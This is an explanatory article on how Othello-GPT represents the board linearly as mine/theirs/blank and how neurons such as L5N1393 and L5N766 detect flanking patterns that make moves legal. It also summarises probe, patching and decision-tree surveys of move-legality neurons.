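# Move-legality neurons in Othello-GPT and the linear board representation they read

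## Othello-GPT and its linear representation of the board

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it on lists of moves from random games, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. They wanted to know whether learning to predict the next move would be enough to produce an internal model of the game, and they found that they could recover the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. Othello-GPT has since become a common test case in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, partly because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves are legal in every position.

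Othello-GPT's computation has roughly two stages. Earlier layers use the list of moves to compute a representation of the board, and later layers use that representation to compute which moves are legal. Researchers have found move-legality neurons in the later layers, each of which activates when the discs around a particular square make it a legal move. To understand what these neurons detect, we first need to know how the network represents the board.

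### The flanking rule

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that it and another disc of the same colour enclose at least one unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. The player then flips the enclosed discs to their own colour. A player with no legal move misses the turn.

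Letters name the rows of the board, A to H downwards, and digits name the columns, 0 to 7 rightwards. From the point of view of the player about to move, each square is "mine", "theirs" or "blank". Here is a piece of the left edge, with the squares that do not matter left out:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | blank | | |
| **D** | | theirs | |
| **E** | | | mine |

The player to move may place a disc on C0 because C0 and E2 enclose the opposing disc on D1. If E2 also held an opposing disc, the move would still be legal along this line if F3 held one of the player's own discs. A flanking pattern is a straight line made up of a blank square, then one or more opposing discs ("theirs"), then one of the player's own discs ("mine"). C0 has sixteen possible flanking patterns across all directions and lengths that fit on the board, and any one of them makes the move legal. Legality is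 therefore an OR over flanking patterns, each an AND over the squares in a line.

The rule for legal moves is the same for both players, so flipping every disc and switching whose turn it is doesn't change which moves are legal.

### The model and its neurons

Othello-GPT has 8 layers and about 25 million parameters, and Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. After each move, it produces a raw score, or logit, for every possible next move, then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the training games consist of random legal moves, the best prediction spreads the probability evenly over the legal moves.

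On games outside the training set, the trained network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a new network on the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. A stricter measure is the total probability the network assigns to illegal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that this total is low for most of the game but climbs to about 7% near the end.

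Inside the network, each position in the list of moves has a vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention heads carry information from earlier moves to later ones, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each position separately. Each layer's MLP contains 2,048 neurons. For a residual stream x, a neuron computes

activation = GELU(w_in · LayerNorm(x) + b)

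and adds activation × w_out back to the stream. LayerNorm rescales the stream to a standard size. GELU is a smooth function that stays near zero for negative inputs and returns large positive inputs almost unchanged. The input vector w_in determines which directions in the stream excite the neuron, the bias b sets how much excitation it needs, and the output vector w_out determines what it writes. With a sufficiently negative bias, a neuron can require several conditions at once, which is roughly what a flanking pattern demands. Layers count from 0, so L5N1393 is neuron 1393 in the sixth of the eight layers.

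Researchers have three main tools for finding out what a neuron contributes.

Direct logit attribution measures how much a component adds to a move's logit by writing straight to the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this as the component's direct effect. For a neuron, it is the activation times the dot product of w_out with the output weights for that move, up to the final rescaling.

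In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) define activation patching as overwriting some of a model's activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. For example, C0 might be legal in one game but not in another. If copying a neuron's value from the first game into the second raises the logit for C0, the neuron causally affects that prediction.

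Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with zero or with its average over many games. The resulting drop in performance measures how much the network relied on that neuron.

Results from the last two tools are harder to interpret in this network because it was trained with dropout, which zeroes random parts of the computation at each step and so favors redundancy. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, saw signs of this redundancy while patching. When he disturbed an earlier component, the final MLP layer lowered one move's logit less than it had before. Ablating a neuron can therefore understate what it normally does. Nanda made this point in passing in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a 2023 write-up of about 20 hours' work whose main finding concerned the board.

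### Reading the board with probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Li and colleagues trained one probe per square to classify it as black, white or empty. A linear probe scores each of these three states by taking the dot product of the residual stream with a vector for that state, then picks the state with the highest score. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer. A non-linear probe, with one hidden layer between the residual stream and the output, reduced the error rate to 1.7%.

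Li and colleagues ran both kinds of probe on an untrained network as a control. Linear probes had error rates of 27% to 29%, and non-linear probes 25% to 26%. Training the network greatly reduced the error of non-linear probes but only slightly reduced that of linear probes, so they concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially non-linear.

That conclusion would have made the neurons hard to interpret, because a neuron reads the residual stream through a single dot product. It can pick up a property directly if the property lies along a direction. Otherwise, an earlier part of the network has to decode the property first. Nanda suspected that there was a simpler representation. The colours that neuron L5N1393 responded to swapped from one move to the next, so he labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, rather than as black or white.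 With these labels, he found the simpler representation.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then measured the difference at each layer. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe classified correctly.

| Layer | Linear, black/white/blank | Non-linear, black/white/blank | Linear, mine/theirs/blank |
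|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | – | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

A linear probe trained on the new labels is more accurate than the non-linear probe was on the old ones. The linear black/white probe has an accuracy of about 75% at every layer.

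A linear probe cannot compute a disc's colour from whose turn it is and whether the disc is "mine" or "theirs". Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let m be +1 for a "mine" disc and −1 for a "theirs" disc. A disc is black when t and m have the same sign and white when they differ, so its colour is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two. Suppose the stream carries t and m along two separate directions. A linear probe computes a weighted sum αt + βm + k, which must be positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases give α + β + k and −α − β + k, which can both be positive only if k is positive. The two white cases give α − β + k and −α + β + k, which can both be negative only if k is negative. No choice of weights therefore satisfies all four cases. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the XOR, and Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' non-linear probes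 had done so.

His own experiments fit this account. When he trained a linear black/white probe only on positions with black to move, so that t was constant, the probe was almost perfectly accurate. It also worked fairly well on white's turns once he swapped its black and white answers, and the probes trained on each side's turns pointed in nearly opposite directions.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the failed black/white probe with a classifier that receives only a record of which player placed each disc and doesn't compute flips. The classifier reaches 80% accuracy and the probe 74%, so the probe's score is no evidence that the network tracks flips in a linear form. With mine/theirs labels, the same flip-free information yields 81%, while the linear probe reaches 99%.

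The result also holds in separately trained networks. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own copy of the network and obtained almost the same figures, with about 75% for black/white and a rise from 90.8% to 99.5% for mine/theirs. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on Othello and on variants with altered rules, and linear mine/theirs probes recovered the board in those networks too.

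### Two directions for each square

A three-way linear probe has three vectors for each square, one each for mine, theirs and blank. Only the differences between them matter, because adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two directions are therefore enough, and Nanda chose these:

- colour direction = mine − theirs
- blank direction = blank − ½ mine − ½ theirs

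The dot product of the residual stream with D1's colour direction is high when D1 is mine and low when it is theirs. The dot product with D1's blank direction shows whether the square is empty or occupied. Nanda said the formula for the blank direction was a convenience with no deep principle behind it, though it worked well in practice. Since the four centre squares are never empty, the whole board needs 64 colour directions and 60 blank directions, which would take up nearly a quarter of the stream's 512 dimensions if each direction had its own dimension.

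These directions seem to hold all the linearly readable information about the board at the point where they apply. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a probe on the stream after layer 5 reached 99.4% accuracy. When the researchers deleted the two directions for each square from the activations and retrained the probe, its accuracy fell to 33%, no better than random guessing.

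### Editing the board

Accurate probes show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues had already tested whether it does. They took a partial game, chose one square, and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the non-linear probe predicted a different disc there. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers could otherwise restore the old disc from unedited information. Then they compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move omitted as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The second result is stronger evidence that the network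 uses the information, because the network cannot have learned the right answers for such boards from its training games.

Gradient descent is a powerful method, however, and it might push the activations into states that have little to do with the network's normal working. Nanda and colleagues replaced it with a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

where p is the probe's direction for the desired state of the square and α sets the strength. On 1,000 test cases, flipping a disc in this way left an average of 0.10 errors. The non-linear method left 0.12, and predictions without any edit had 2.72. Erasing a disc by pushing along the blank direction worked about as well. The network's later computation therefore responds to these directions as the probe's labels predict, although late in the game it often arrives at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board.

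Hazineh and colleagues also changed the board at one layer at a time and found that the edits worked mostly in the middle layers. Edits at the last two layers had no visible effect on the predicted moves, even though probes read the board there with near-peak accuracy. They inferred that the network finishes computing the board and uses it around the middle layers, and that the copy still present at the end has little further effect. In his first experiments, Nanda similarly got good results by reversing a square's colour coordinate after layer 4, just before the layer that contains L5N1393.

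### How the square directions relate to one another

So far the board has appeared as a long list of separate directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, showed that the list has a shorter description. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state (mine, theirs or blank), and it converts the residual stream into a matrix B. The score for a square s being in state c is then

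score(s, c) = r_s · B f_c

so that all 64 squares share the same three state vectors. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the parameters of the ordinary linear probe. A generic compression of the linear probe to the same size managed only 85%, which suggests that the saving comes from the split into squares and states in particular. The state vectors need just two dimensions. One separates blank from occupied and the other separates mine from theirs, the same two contrasts that Nanda had picked by hand.

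The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, which the network was never given. About 60% of a square vector's nearest neighbours are vectors for adjacent squares on the board, well above the share in two control probes. Edits through the new probe changed the predicted moves as reliably as edits along the linear directions. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network stores the board in this factored form, and they left the question of how the form relates to the network's mechanisms for later work.

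The directions for nearby squares may overlap, which matters when interpreting a neuron's weights. Nanda warned of this in his own analysis. He compared neurons' input vectors with the board directions without first making those directions perpendicular, so the same part of a vector could count towards more than one square.

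## How neuron L5N1393 was found and what it detects

Nanda found L5N1393 before he had any board directions to compare it with. He started from the network's outputs because they are easy to interpret: legal moves should have high logits and illegal moves low ones. Using direct logit attribution on an arbitrary game, he measured how much each layer contributed to the logits of a few moves. The MLPs of layers 5 and 6 and the attention heads of layer 7 contributed most, and a more systematic comparison of legal and illegal moves supported this.

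That narrowed the search to a few layers, but each MLP has 2,048 neurons, and most positions have several legal moves that may depend on different neurons. He needed two games that differed in only one way to isolate one part of the computation.

### Changing one move

Such pairs are hard to construct in Othello because every input has to be a list of legal moves, and changing an early move can alter everything that follows. Nanda settled for changing only the last move. He took the first 30 moves of a game and replaced the 30th, H0, with G0. C0 was a legal next move in the original game but not in the altered one. Its logit was therefore high in the original run and low in the altered run, and copying activations between the runs would show which activations accounted for the difference.

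He first patched the output of each layer. MLP5, MLP6 and MLP0 (the MLPs of layers 5, 6 and 0) had large effects on C0's logit. MLP4 and the attention heads of layer 7 had small effects, and the remaining layers had none. MLP0 probably matters because it is the first MLP to process the last move, the only part of the input that changed. MLP5 and MLP6 come after the network has computed most of the board, so they are more likely to calculate legality.

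Next he compared each neuron's direct logit attribution for C0 in the two runs. Most neurons made almost no difference, which left about ten to explain. Two of these were in layer 7, and their effects of +2.43 and −2.47 nearly cancelled.

### Restoring and removing single neurons

Copying a neuron's value from the altered game into the original removes the neuron's contribution, which tests whether the network needs it. Copying in the other direction tests whether that neuron is enough to bring C0's logit back up. The network has about 16,000 neurons, too many to patch this way one by one in a quick investigation, so Nanda tried those whose activations differed most between the games.

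When he took neurons away, none proved necessary, although the layer 7 neurons mattered a little. When he restored them, several had a large effect. Restoring L5N1393 alone moved C0's logit 75% of the way from its value in the altered game to its value in the original. This effect was much larger than the neuron's direct logit attribution.

Dropout encourages redundancy, which can explain why restoring one neuron recovers most of the logit even though removing it has little effect. Suppose, as a simplification, that C0's logit is high whenever at least one of three neurons is active. In the original game all three are active, so removing one changes nothing. In the altered game none is active, so restoring one fully restores the logit. The real network fits this model only roughly, since restoring L5N1393 recovered 75% rather than 100%.

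The patching result differs from direct logit attribution because layers 6 and 7 process what L5N1393 writes to the residual stream in layer 5. Patching measures all the effects of this processing as well as the neuron's direct contribution.

To see those responses, Nanda compared the original run, the altered run, and the altered run with L5N1393 restored. In the two unpatched runs, MLP7 as a whole hardly affected C0's logit, though each had one dominant MLP7 neuron that pushed the logit strongly down. Restoring L5N1393 greatly weakened this push, and MLP7's overall contribution became significant. Part of the 75% therefore seems to come from layer 7 lowering the logit less than usual. Some layer 6 neurons also changed, and he thought these were more likely to be part of the real calculation.

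He guessed that the layer 7 response was a side effect of dropout. The response resembled the behaviour of certain attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Those heads normally lower the score of the correct answer, but they lower it less when researchers ablate the heads that raise it. Such a response would also help hide the loss when someone removes a single neuron from Othello-GPT.

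The 75% figure comes from one game and one changed move. It was a good reason to study L5N1393, but it does not measure how much the network relies on the neuron in general.

### The boards that activate the neuron

Patching had shown that L5N1393 affects C0. To find out what activates the neuron, Nanda ran the network on 50 games, about 3,000 moves, and took the 30 moves where the neuron was most active. He then averaged the boards at those moves, counting a black disc as 1, a white disc as −1 and an empty square as 0.

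The neuron distinguishes the player's discs from the opponent's, rather than black from white. Some of the top boards had a black disc on D1 and a white disc on E2, and others had the reverse. Within a game the neuron was active on every other move, but in some games these were black's turns and in others white's. When Nanda reversed the colours on alternate moves before averaging, he found that all 30 positions had an opposing disc on D1 and one of the player's own on E2.

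This also explains the alternation. The discs on D1 and E2 can stay unchanged for many turns while the player to move keeps changing. If D1 is black and E2 is white, then D1 is theirs and E2 is mine on white's turn, and the labels swap on black's turn. The neuron can therefore be active only on white's turns until one of those discs flips.

The averages are less informative about C0, because an average of 0 could mean that a square was always empty or that it was mine as often as theirs. Thirty positions from 50 games are not necessarily independent either, since several could come from one stretch of the same game. Combining the averages with the neuron's input weights, Nanda proposed that L5N1393 detects

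C0 blank AND D1 theirs AND E2 mine

This is C0's shortest flanking pattern along the downward diagonal.

The hypothesis may also explain why replacing H0 with G0 made C0 illegal. No straight line from H0 passes through D1 or E2, so playing H0 cannot flip either disc. G0 has a line through E2 but none through D1. If this pattern made C0 legal in the original game, G0 must have broken it by flipping E2. The following invented position shows how that could happen. The labels are from the point of view of the player who moves next, and the arrows mark what changes if the opponent plays G0.

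| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | blank | | | |
| **D** | | theirs | | theirs |
| **E** | | | mine → theirs | |
| **F** | | mine → theirs | | blank |
| **G** | blank → theirs | | | |

If the opponent plays H0, the player keeps the disc on E2 and C0 is legal. If the opponent plays G0, the discs on G0 and D3 enclose those on F1 and E2, and both flip. The diagonal from C0 then has opposing discs on D1 and E2 followed by a blank square, so the player cannot flank them by playing C0.

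### How one neuron can compute the pattern

A neuron can check for three conditions by adding up the evidence for each and requiring a total that only all three together can reach. The numbers here are illustrative and are not L5N1393's real weights. Let

- c = 1 if C0 is blank, and 0 if it is occupied
- d = +1 if D1 is theirs, 0 if it is blank, and −1 if it is mine
- e = +1 if E2 is mine, 0 if it is blank, and −1 if it is theirs

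With a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −2.5, the neuron computes

activation = GELU(c + d + e − 2.5)

| C0 | D1 | E2 | c + d + e | After bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | theirs | mine | 3 | +0.5 | 0.35 |
| occupied | theirs | mine | 2 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| blank | blank | mine | 2 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| blank | mine | mine | 1 | −1.5 | −0.10 |
| blank | mine | theirs | −1 | −3.5 | about 0 |

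Only the full pattern gives a positive activation, because with one condition missing the sum is at most 2 and the bias takes it below zero. Any bias between −2 and −3 would separate the cases the same way. The last row has the same discs as the first but from the other player's point of view, so this toy neuron also switches off on alternate turns.

The small negative activations in the table come from GELU, whose output never falls below about −0.17. A neuron with a slightly negative activation is practically off and writes very little to the stream. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which tries to reverse-engineer the earlier stage of the computation, uses GELU's minimum to judge from differences in mean activation whether a neuron is positive when a rule holds and negative when it does not.

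The toy neuron misses C0's other flanking patterns. If D1 and E2 are both theirs and F3 is mine, C0 is legal, but the sum is only 1 and the neuron stays off. If L5N1393 works the same way, it covers the case where a move on C0 would flip exactly one disc along this diagonal, and the network has to handle longer lines and other directions in some other way. Nanda noted that if such specific detectors are useful, the network may have to handle a combinatorial explosion of similar configurations.

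A real neuron's inputs are also noisier. The evidence for each square comes from a dot product with the residual stream, so its size can vary from one position to another. LayerNorm rescales the whole stream by an amount that depends on everything in it, and the neuron's input vector may pick up information unrelated to these three squares.

### Comparing the hypothesis with the weights

After training his probes, Nanda tested the hypothesis by calculating the cosine similarity between the neuron's input weight vector w_in and each board direction. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The strongest matches were C0 blank, D1 theirs and E2 mine.

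This evidence is fairly independent of the top 30 boards. Nanda found L5N1393 by patching, before the probes existed, and he trained the probes to predict the board without reference to any neuron. The procedure therefore did not force the weights to match the squares he had already identified.

He also reported that the space spanned by the board directions accounts for 64% of the neuron's input. One way to picture this is as the share of w_in's squared length that lies in that space. The 124 board directions span at most 124 of the stream's 512 dimensions, so the expected share for a random vector is at most about 24%. L5N1393 therefore reads from the board representation much more than chance would predict.

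The figure is for the whole board, however, not for C0, D1 and E2 alone. It also leaves 36% of the input vector unexplained. The effect of that remainder on the activation depends on how much the residual stream varies along the directions involved.

The 64% would be hard to divide among individual squares because the board directions are not perpendicular. Suppose a neuron's input vector points exactly along D1's direction, which has a cosine of 0.5 with a neighbouring square's direction. The input vector then also has a cosine of 0.5 with the neighbour's direction, even though D1 alone accounts for the whole vector. Adding the squared cosines gives 1.25, or 125% of the vector. Projecting onto the combined space avoids this double counting in the total, but the match with any one square may still be partly due to its direction's overlap with those of other squares.

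The match with C0 blank could partly reflect sensitivity to earlier evidence that C0 is legal, rather than to C0 being blank. Nanda trained these probes on the stream after layer 6, by which point L5N1393 and other neurons have already added evidence about legal moves to it. A square must be blank to be a legal move, and the blank directions overlap with the output directions for the same squares.

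*othello gpt 1* (2025) uses the same way of reading weights to find a similar neuron in a separately trained, smaller model that plays on a 6×6 board. The neuron's input weights match F2 blank, F3 theirs and F4 mine, and its output weights raise the logit for F2. These squares form a flanking pattern along a row, with the same structure as the diagonal pattern proposed for L5N1393.

### Evidence against a clean reading

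The neuron's output weights fit the hypothesis less well than its input weights. L5N1393 strongly raises the logit for C0, as expected, but also slightly raises the logit for D1. The hypothesized pattern includes an opposing disc on D1, so D1 can never be a legal move when the pattern is present. Nanda considered this inconsistent with his interpretation and did not resolve it. He cautioned that direct logit attribution can mislead when a neuron acts mainly through later layers, and the patching experiment suggests that much of L5N1393's effect is indirect.

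The extra push towards D1 may also have very little effect on the network's loss. In the games Nanda examined, legal moves had log probabilities of around −2 and illegal moves around −11 (a probability of roughly 0.002%). Even if a small push doubled or tripled that probability, D1 would remain extremely unlikely, and training would do little to correct the error. This would explain why the anomaly could persist, but not how it arose.

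Nanda found a more serious problem when he looked at the neuron's full range of activations. The top 30 boards show what is present when L5N1393 is most active, but not how often the pattern occurs without activating it. He therefore made a spectrum plot, which has one histogram of the neuron's activation for positions with the proposed pattern and another for positions without it. If the neuron detected exactly this pattern, the first histogram would lie mostly at high values and the second at low values.

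Almost all the high activations came from positions with the pattern. But many positions with the pattern had negative activations, meaning the neuron was practically off. The pattern therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for a high activation. The toy neuron, by contrast, is active whenever the pattern is present.

Nanda thought that L5N1393 might still detect a single feature, but one more specific than he had hypothesized, with a further condition he had not identified. The unexplained 36% of its input vector and its weights on the rest of the board could encode such a condition. He also pointed out that a spectrum plot can miss a neuron's second role if that role arises so rarely that it looks like noise or never occurs in the sample. Even a neuron with a single role can be expected to show some overlap between the histograms, and he suggested judging the overlap by whether the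 activations in it help the network predict moves.

He described further tests but did not run them. He would first examine the positions with the pattern where the neuron's activation was most positive and most negative, look for what distinguished them, and refine the hypothesis. If the new version separated the histograms more cleanly, he would test it causally, for example by replacing the neuron's activation with its average and checking whether the predictions changed as expected. Because of the redundancy he had already seen, a small change in C0's logit would not rule out the hypothesis.

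Nanda wrote that he would "love to see someone finish this analysis". Commenters on his main write-up mostly discussed whether language models learn models of the world, and none took up the question of L5N1393.

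## Surveys of move-legality neurons across the network

L5N1393's proposed pattern is one of sixteen that can make C0 a legal move, and C0 is one of 60 squares where a player can place a disc. If the network relies on neurons like this one, it must have many of them. Two later surveys tested neurons throughout the network to find out how many there are and which patterns they cover.

### How many patterns there are

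A flanking pattern depends on its blank square, its direction and the number of discs it flanks. Suppose k squares lie beyond the blank square in some direction. The player's own disc can be on any of them except the nearest, so there are k − 1 patterns in that direction. For C0, the counts are:

| Direction from C0 | Squares beyond it | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| up | 2 | 1 |
| up and right | 2 | 1 |
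| right | 7 | 6 |
| down and right | 5 | 4 |
| down | 5 | 4 |

The whole board has 672 patterns along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, or 1,036 in total. The four centre squares account for 76 of these, but they hold discs from the start and can never be legal moves. That leaves 960 patterns, with 15 to 18 for each playable square. Of these, 304 flank one disc, 228 flank two and 428 flank three or more.

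The combinatorial explosion that Nanda worried about is fairly mild for this part of the computation. Any one pattern is enough to make a move legal, so the network doesn't need separate detectors for combinations of patterns. A single layer has 2,048 neurons, more than twice the number of patterns.

### Treating neurons as on/off detectors

A team in a research training programme under Nanda made the first survey in the summer of 2024. They ran the network on 60,000 board positions and treated each neuron as a classifier that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold. They then compared the positions where a neuron was on with the positions that contained particular flanking patterns.

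Two quantities describe how well such a detector works. Precision is the share of the "on" positions that contain the pattern, and recall is the share of positions with the pattern where the neuron is on. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score reaches 1 only when precision and recall are both perfect. A neuron that never fires without its pattern but misses half the pattern's occurrences scores 0.67. Nanda's spectrum plot suggests that L5N1393 has this kind of profile.

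A neuron can also respond to several patterns, so the team scored each neuron against a group of patterns. A good detector is on when at least one pattern in the group is present and off otherwise. The team counted only neurons whose patterns all make the same move legal, because otherwise a neuron that is active at every move would count as a perfect detector for the group of all possible patterns.

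One survey found 610 move-legality neurons with an F1 score above 0.99, nearly all outside the first three layers. Those in layers 4, 5 and 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns. Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 and considering all neurons raised coverage to 90.6%.

The team counted 1,036 patterns, including 76 that never occur. If the percentages are shares of that total, coverage could not exceed 92.7%, and the two results correspond to about 81% and 98% of the 960 playable patterns. The higher figure is weaker evidence for dedicated detectors because it may include neurons that respond to patterns for several different moves. Under the stricter count, many neurons must cover more than one pattern, since 610 neurons could not cover about 780 patterns if each covered only one.

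These neurons compute legality over several layers. The team applied the network's output weights to the residual stream after each layer, a method called the logit lens, and saw the scores of legal moves rise gradually. Illegal moves on blank squares next to a disc tended to score higher than other illegal moves. The team suspected that the network had learned a rough rule that a legal move must have an occupied neighbour, which is necessary but not sufficient.

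Cao and colleagues trained linear probes at the end of layer 5 that accurately separated legal moves from illegal ones. The probes also distinguished three kinds of illegal move: a move onto an occupied square, a move that flanks nothing, and a move that would be legal only if it were the opponent's turn.

### Neurons that promote moves and neurons that suppress them

A high F1 score shows that a neuron's activity matches a pattern, but not that the network uses that activity. The 2024 team therefore ablated each neuron in games containing one of its patterns. In layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5% on average, while that of every other move rose by 0.03%. These are evidently percentage points, because gains of 0.03 on each of 59 other moves add up to roughly the 1.5 lost.

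The effect is small. If ten moves are legal and each has a probability of 10%, lowering one move's probability to 8.5% requires reducing its logit by only about 0.18. This agrees with Nanda's earlier result that removing single neurons had little effect on C0.

In layer 7, ablation instead raised the probability of the corresponding move by 15 percentage points on average, so these neurons normally suppress legal moves. Their output weights are consistent with this, since almost all of the neurons strongly lower the logit of the move whose patterns they detect. In the example with ten legal moves, a rise from 10% to 25% requires the move's logit to increase by about 1.1.

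Suppressing a legal move can improve the network's prediction, because the best prediction here gives every legal move the same probability, however many patterns support it. Suppose one move has three flanking patterns and another has one. If each pattern's neurons add to the move's logit, the first move's logit will end up too high, and a late neuron can correct this by lowering it. The team proposed that layer 7 makes this correction.

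Nanda had suggested instead that the suppression he saw in layer 7 arose because dropout trained later neurons to compensate when earlier ones were missing. The two explanations are compatible, because a neuron that pushes a move down in proportion to the evidence for that move will both level out the legal moves and push less when part of the evidence is removed. The ablations show that suppression occurs but do not distinguish between the two explanations.

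### Describing each neuron with a decision tree

The on/off survey started from flanking patterns and looked for neurons that matched them. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues instead fitted a model to each neuron and then read the rule from that model. Two members of the 2024 team also worked on this study, so the surveys are not fully independent.

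They used regression trees, which predict a number through a series of yes/no tests. A tree might first test whether D1 holds an opponent's disc, and the answer determines the next test. After at most four tests, a position reaches an endpoint, or leaf. The prediction is the neuron's average activation over the training positions that reached the same leaf. A tree of this depth has at most sixteen leaves, so people can inspect all its rules.

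The trees could use 320 features of each position, five for each square. Three recorded whether the square was mine, theirs or blank, and the other two recorded whether it was the last square played and whether the last move had flipped it. Singh and colleagues trained the trees on 6,000 games, after finding in a test with a related kind of tree that more games added little. The trees performed about equally well when they used the network's version of the board, read along the probe directions, instead of the true board.

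They measured the fit by R². If a is a neuron's actual activation, â the tree's prediction and ā the neuron's average activation, then

R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²

An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than always guessing the average. In layer 5, decision trees predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%) with an R² above 0.7. These may not all be move-legality neurons, because a tree can describe any rule about the board, including one about flipped discs. An R² above 0.7 can also leave up to 30% of the variation in a neuron's activation unexplained. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, attributes much of this unexplained variation to neurons that carry more than one meaning.

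Trees predicted the activations better than lasso regression, a linear method that sets most of its weights to zero, as expected of neurons that detect patterns. A linear model has to add the same amount for an opposing disc on D1 whether or not C0 is blank, whereas a pattern neuron should respond to the disc only when the other conditions hold. Trees also predicted whether neurons were on or off better than RIPPER, an older method that learns lists of AND rules.

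Singh and colleagues then compared the features each method selected with those suggested by the neuron's input weights. They calculated the cosine similarity between the weights and the probe directions, as Nanda had done for L5N1393, and kept the features whose similarity was more than two standard deviations from the mean. The trees' selections matched this list more closely than the other methods' did. The comparison is useful because the trees use only boards and activations, while the list comes from the weights, but it is inexact because the probe directions overlap.

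### How one neuron can cover two patterns

Each path through a tree to a high activation is an AND of the tests along it, so a tree with several such paths describes its neuron as an OR of ANDs. The rule for legal moves has the same form.

Neuron L5N766 is an example. Its tree has two high-activation rules:

| D1 | E2 | F3 | G4 | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | theirs | mine | any | 1.54 |
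| blank | theirs | theirs | mine | 1.06 |

Both patterns make D1 legal along the same diagonal. The first flanks one disc and the second flanks two. The toy neuron used earlier to explain L5N1393 could detect only the shorter kind of pattern, but different weights allow a single neuron to detect both. For illustration, suppose the input is the sum of these amounts:

- 2 if D1 is blank
- 2 if E2 is theirs
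- 2 if F3 is mine, or 1 if it is theirs
- 1 if G4 is mine

Every other state contributes 0, and the bias is −5.5. The important cases, with D1 blank and E2 theirs, are:

| F3 | G4 | Sum | After bias | D1 legal along this diagonal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mine | mine | 7 | +1.5 | yes |
| mine | blank or theirs | 6 | +0.5 | yes |
| theirs | mine | 6 | +0.5 | yes |
| theirs | blank or theirs | 5 | −0.5 | not by these two patterns |
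| blank | mine | 5 | −0.5 | no |

If D1 is occupied or E2 is not theirs, the sum is at most 5, so the neuron stays off. These are not L5N766's real weights, but they show that one neuron can cover two patterns. They also give the shorter pattern a higher average activation, as in L5N766's tree.

The four-test limit makes longer patterns harder to find. A pattern that flanks three discs involves five squares: one blank, three theirs and one mine. Each test checks only one square, so a path with four tests cannot check all five. A depth-4 tree therefore cannot exactly represent the 428 of the 960 playable patterns that flank three or more discs.

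Even a pattern with two flanked discs can exceed the depth limit if the tests come in an inefficient order. L5N766's second rule originally had five tests because its path tested F3 twice, first establishing that it was not mine and later that it was theirs. Its tree must therefore be deeper than those in the main survey. A neuron for long patterns may still get a fairly high R² from an approximate rule that leaves out one square, especially if exceptions are rare. But the count of 913 could exclude neurons that follow exact but long rules, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

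They also wrote a tool that takes a pattern and returns the neurons whose rules match it. Their example query is exactly the pattern Nanda proposed for L5N1393, but they do not report which neurons it returns or how well a tree fits L5N1393. The published results therefore do not show whether that neuron has an additional condition.

### Replacing and removing the neurons

Singh and colleagues tested whether the rules captured what these neurons contribute to the network's predictions. For neurons with an R² above 0.7, they replaced the activations with the trees' predictions. They did this for groups of layers at once, leaving out layer 7 because simple rules described it poorly. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, and its output probabilities changed little. When they instead set the same neurons to zero or to their average activations, performance dropped sharply, especially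 for neurons in layers 5 and 6.

The trees therefore preserve most of what the network uses from these neurons. But the neurons below the cutoff still worked normally, so the experiment does not show that the rules alone could predict legal moves.

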